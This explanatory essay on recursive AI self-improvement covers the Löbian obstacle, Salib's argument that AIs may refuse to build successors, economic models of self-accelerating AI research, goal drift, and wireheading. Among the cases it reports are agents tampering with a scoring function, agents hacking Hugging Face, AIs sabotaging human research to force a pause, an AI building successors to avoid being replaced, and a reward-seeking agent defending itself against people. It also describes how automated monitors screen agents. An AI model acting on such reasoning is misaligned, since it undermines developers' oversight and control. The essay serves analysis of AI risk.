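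The reply was that fixing the procedure does not fix what it produces. If nobody understands the algorithm inside a trained network, nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent, with its own views about self-improvement. Guarantees about what the network eventually converges to would help little, because convergence takes too long in any learning system worth building. The commenter hoped that good enough guarantees would keep such agents contained, but doubted that people could learn how to provide them within two decades.

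The 2011 proposal for a fixed proof searcher had a similar weakness, because the searcher could install a problem solver that modified itself. A fixed top level removes the Löbian obstacle only if the system below it cannot take over the decision about what to install next. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed top level in this sense, but some of its agents still tampered with a scoring function.

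### Löb's theorem in the papers of 2026

Löb's theorem plays only a small part in recent papers on recursive self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses it to argue that a self-improving program cannot prove its own soundness.

Their program instead simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. They conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can model itself in this way, and they find no evidence that current language models can fully do so.

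Simulation avoids the Löbian obstacle for the same reason testing does, and it has the same drawback, because a rewrite can behave well for the simulated steps and fail later. Zhang and colleagues also argue that their program can be made equivalent to a Gödel machine, and that it then inherits the machine's guarantee of optimality. But such a program must also find proofs before it rewrites itself, so the earlier doubt about whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself applies here too.

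Their review of existing systems supports the critics of 2013 more directly. They find that practical systems have replaced Schmidhuber's guarantees with statistical estimates. One system estimates how productive an agent's descendants will be, and another develops its evaluators alongside its agents. They attribute stalls in self-improvement to unreliable feedback and training data polluted by earlier models' output, not to Löb's theorem. Some of the experiments behind this diagnosis used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how soon current systems would stall.

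### How the predictions have fared

Steinhardt's forecast about logical approaches has held up so far, since the most capable AI systems are neural networks trained on data. Language models can now plan and write code for their successors, although nobody has produced a general solution to the obstacle. This counts against the idea that developers would have to solve it before building capable AI. It doesn't refute the paper's defenders, who had said they were not predicting that the obstacle would block AI.

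Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example has also held up better than Steinhardt and Amodei expected. The experiment with implanted beliefs suggests that OpenAI's o3 model could represent the difference between a goal and its measure and still pursue the measure. This is a reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't show that proof would work better, since a Gödel machine could wirehead too.

The argument about a billion rewrites remains untested. If each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds carried a one in 1,000 risk of failure, the total risk would be only about 8%, and the developers would have a good chance of noticing a fault and going back to an earlier version. Over a billion rewrites, the same risk would make failure practically certain unless something corrected the errors along the way. In 2013 the two sides disagreed about whether better tests and human oversight could provide that correction,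 or whether it would need something closer to proof. No experiment has yet come near the scale needed to settle that disagreement.

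## What stalled, collapsed or wireheading systems would mean for AI risk

The argument about a billion rewrites concerns what an AI would need to improve itself safely. An AI that lacked this might refuse to build successors, or it might build them anyway and gradually lose its original goals or safeguards. Wireheading could instead leave an AI in control of its own reward, with no further use for the outside world. Some people find it reassuring that an AI might stall or wirehead, but both hopes depend on what the AI is trying to achieve.

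### An AI that declines to build its successor

The usual argument for expecting runaway self-improvement is that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that people who make this argument also believe that a more capable AI with different goals endangers whoever builds it. He argues that if this is true for people, it is also true for an AI that builds a more capable one.

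One of his examples is an AI that earns rewards in training for making paper clips. It may come to value bending metal, because that is how it earned the rewards. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, and the successor finds that casting clips is faster than bending them, the successor may come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but by the first AI's standards it would waste metal. The first AI cannot copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal exists only as a pattern across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

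In Salib's argument, an AI rejects a successor because it thinks the successor may well want something else, not because it lacks a proof. This obstacle to self-improvement therefore does not depend on Löb's theorem.

According to Salib, whether an AI stops improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects recognising the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment first. An AI that learned to align its successors early would not need to pause, but Salib thinks this is likely only if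 alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case, people would probably solve it soon too.

The weakest premise is that the AI does better by refusing to build a successor. Suppose its present prospects are worth 10 to it, a successor that shares its goals is worth 100, and one that does not is worth 0. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above 10%. An AI that accepted some risk would build it at 99%, while one that insisted on proof would still refuse. Refusing may not protect the AI's prospects either. Salib notes that developers will probably stop running a model once they have a better one. An AI that expected this might prefer building a successor that may not share its goals to being replaced by one that its developers designed without regard to them.

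The AI might also keep its goals in a fixed part of itself and improve the rest. Salib considers a version in which the AI and its successor learn from the same reward function, and replies that they could still learn different goals from it. That reply is good when building a successor means training a new network, but weaker when the network stays the same, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote only the code around its language model. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement, but thinks a much faster copy might still develop new priorities.

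Salib acknowledges that developers could waste the pause by building superhuman AI themselves. He suggests that a few capable AIs might work together to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that could secretly sabotage research at several companies would already have escaped human control and might use the same abilities for other purposes.

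### Whether improvement gets harder

An AI that wanted to improve itself might still stall if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines this using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the growth is only linear. An AI that is ten times as intelligent then applies ten times the effort to a problem ten times as hard, so it still improves by the same amount each year.

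Benthall then turns to prediction, which he considers part of every kind of intelligence. A Bayesian agent can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or obtaining better data. It cannot be more accurate than an exact application of Bayes' rule, or faster than its hardware allows. It also cannot improve its prior intelligently, because the prior is by definition what it believed before it learned anything. The agent can therefore improve only through better hardware and better data, both of which it has to get from its environment.

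Benthall does not claim that this rules out an intelligence explosion. Limits of this kind exist, but their existence doesn't show how far below them present systems are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI that designs a successor also has an advantage over Benthall's agent, because it can use everything it has learned to choose the successor's starting assumptions. Even linear growth could eventually produce a dangerous system.

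His suggestion that a system finds the easy improvements first has more support. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder describes a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. But the task was hard for people too, as METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that did not work.

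Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI's growing usefulness in research can outweigh this increasing difficulty. In their basic model, better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or computing power only if:

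a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, b is their effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement. If a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, then a + bc = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful in research, so that c = 1.6, then a + bc would be 1.2, and growth would speed up. The speed-up might not last, because a shortage of data, researchers or computing power could reduce b or c.

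Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. They calculate that to meet it, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-accelerating. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, whereas 15% would multiply it by about 4.

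In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call these estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. If that delay is long, strong feedback could take a while to show up in the data, which adds to the uncertainty.

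### AI systems that already work on their successors

Developers already give AI systems much of the work of building new ones, without waiting for proofs of safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads", the fourth level of a scale from 0 to 5, means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously.

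Other figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but human review of that code has become the bottleneck. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending reflects how much researchers use AI but doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

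METR (2026), an outside research group, concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's size and wording made it weak evidence.

METR then studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, in an assessment published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, though it considers this share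 very uncertain. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

METR acknowledges that its estimate may be too high, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

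Doubling the pace is a large change, but it does not meet the economists' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that progress keeps speeding up even with fixed inputs. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so its inputs were not fixed. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within the next 12 months, but said it might have missed one.

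These figures show that the Löbian obstacle is not holding back current AI development, because neither the developers nor the models require proof that a successor is safe. They are a weaker test of Salib's argument, which concerns AI agents that choose whether to improve themselves to achieve their own goals and excludes tools that people use to improve AI. A supervised model that completes research tasks may have no long-term goal that a successor could threaten. But his argument also gives no reassurance while companies can use such models to build more capable ones.

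Where AI development has paused, people decided to pause it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

### Goals that change along the way

A system that improves itself without good grounds for trusting its successors could lose the goals or safeguards it began with. Each version judges the next by its own standards, so small shifts in those standards can accumulate. Suppose each version accepts a successor only if the two would make the same choice in 99% of cases. If the disagreements at each step are independent of earlier ones and never restore an original choice, the hundredth successor would make the same choices as the original in only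 about 37% of cases, even though every successor passed the test.

Drift makes an AI more dangerous if its original goals and safeguards were reasonably good and its abilities keep growing. Each improvement then gives the system more power to pursue goals its designers never approved. If the original goals were bad, drift might make little difference or even help, but no one could rely on it to help.

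Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. An agent that wants to keep its goals can still approve a faulty successor by mistake. Salib's AI would stop improving itself if it recognised this danger, but a system that did not recognise it, or whose developers were in a hurry, would carry on.

Experiments have already found smaller versions of the problem, in which training weakened safeguards that nobody was trying to change. Pu and colleagues describe agents that became more likely to take unsafe actions after learning from records of harmless tasks they had completed. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but also made them refuse legitimate requests more often. Ordinary further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

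A system that can revise its own tests can drift in another way. In one experiment, a system developed its skills together with the program that evaluated them. When the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, a measure of report quality passed nearly everything, while a separate skill score improved. In Moser and colleagues' chain of updates, a program's measured score rises as its true score falls, without any change to the test. If the test can also change, measured scores are no longer comparable from one version to the next.

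The main objection to the drift argument is that errors need not accumulate. If the developers compare every successor with the original, a 99% rule keeps the hundredth version within 1% of it. They can also restore an earlier version when they find a fault. These replies are strong as long as the system cannot alter the comparison and people understand its results. Comparison becomes harder once successors do work that the original could not do, because there is no original choice to compare with. Changes in such work are also the hardest for people to judge.

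Nobody knows how fast a system would drift over a long series of rewrites. The studies of self-improving systems that Pu and colleagues compare run for 15 self-edits, two training cycles or 100 rounds of search. Most studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure focus on gains in ability. Companies already use automated safeguards at a much larger scale. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Oversight therefore depends heavily on automated checks, but these figures don't measure how many problems the checks miss.

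### Whether a wireheading AI would leave people alone

On the hopeful view, wireheading would make an AI harmless. An AI that had set its reward to the maximum might stop doing anything else, like the rats with electrodes, and one that wireheaded early would never become very capable.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent would try to avoid "counterfeit utility", so wireheading may not be the usual result. The agent would use its present goals to judge any plan to fake success, and faking success does not achieve those goals. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent likewise judges changes to its utility function by its current one. Such an agent would not wirehead, so people could not rely on wireheading to disarm it.

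Other agents do want the reward itself. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent could still have reasons to acquire resources after taking control of its reward. It might want the reward to last longer, to be larger or to be safer from interruption. Cohen and colleagues similarly argued that an advanced agent that learns its goals from rewards would want to prevent people from restoring the original reward signal, and could always use more energy to make its control slightly more secure.

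The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the cleaning robot has taped a photograph of a clean floor over its camera and now gets a reward of 1 every day. There is a 1% chance each day that someone will remove the photograph for good. The robot could spend 20 days building defences, during which it would get no reward and the risk would stay the same. Afterwards the daily risk would be only 0.01%. The expected total reward is then:

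| Days the robot cares about | Leave the photograph unguarded | Build defences first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 63 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 763 |

A robot that looks ahead less than about 95 days does better by leaving the photograph alone. With a horizon of 1,000 days, it gains a lot by building defences, and anyone who might remove the photograph becomes a threat. Giving less weight to later rewards has much the same effect as shortening the horizon.

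The table assumes that the robot always succeeds. If its attempt had only a 10% chance of working and failure meant no reward, building defences would be worth about 76 over 1,000 days, less than 99. A weak agent might therefore behave harmlessly for a long time and become dangerous only when it was likely to win, so watching it while it was weak would not show what it would do later.

The risk also depends on what the agent maximises. If its reward has no upper limit, it could gain by building more memory to store a larger number. If it wants as many steps of maximum reward as possible, it has a reason to protect its hardware and power supply. If it has rewritten its utility function to return 1 for every outcome, including being switched off, it has no reason to defend anything, because it cannot do better or worse. Such an agent is still not safe to leave running, because it also has no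 reason to avoid causing damage. And before the rewrite, when it could still do worse, it might have acted against anyone who could stop it.

A modest goal does not necessarily solve the problem. Salib, citing Bostrom, gives the example of a powerful AI whose only task is to clean one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check its work repeatedly, because it could never be completely certain that no dust remained. This follows if the AI maximises the probability that the room is clean. An AI that stopped once it was 99% sure would not have this reason to continue, but its designers would have to make sure that later versions kept the stopping rule.

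An agent can also do harm before it reaches a stable end state. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a years-long plan to protect their reward.

Salib thinks obvious wireheading will be rare in finished systems because developers will discard models that show signs of it early in training. He says this screening makes deceptive reward hacking less likely but does not rule it out. Developers would easily notice a model that faked its reward and stopped working. They would be more likely to miss one that did useful work while also interfering with its reward, and they might then use it to help build the next model.
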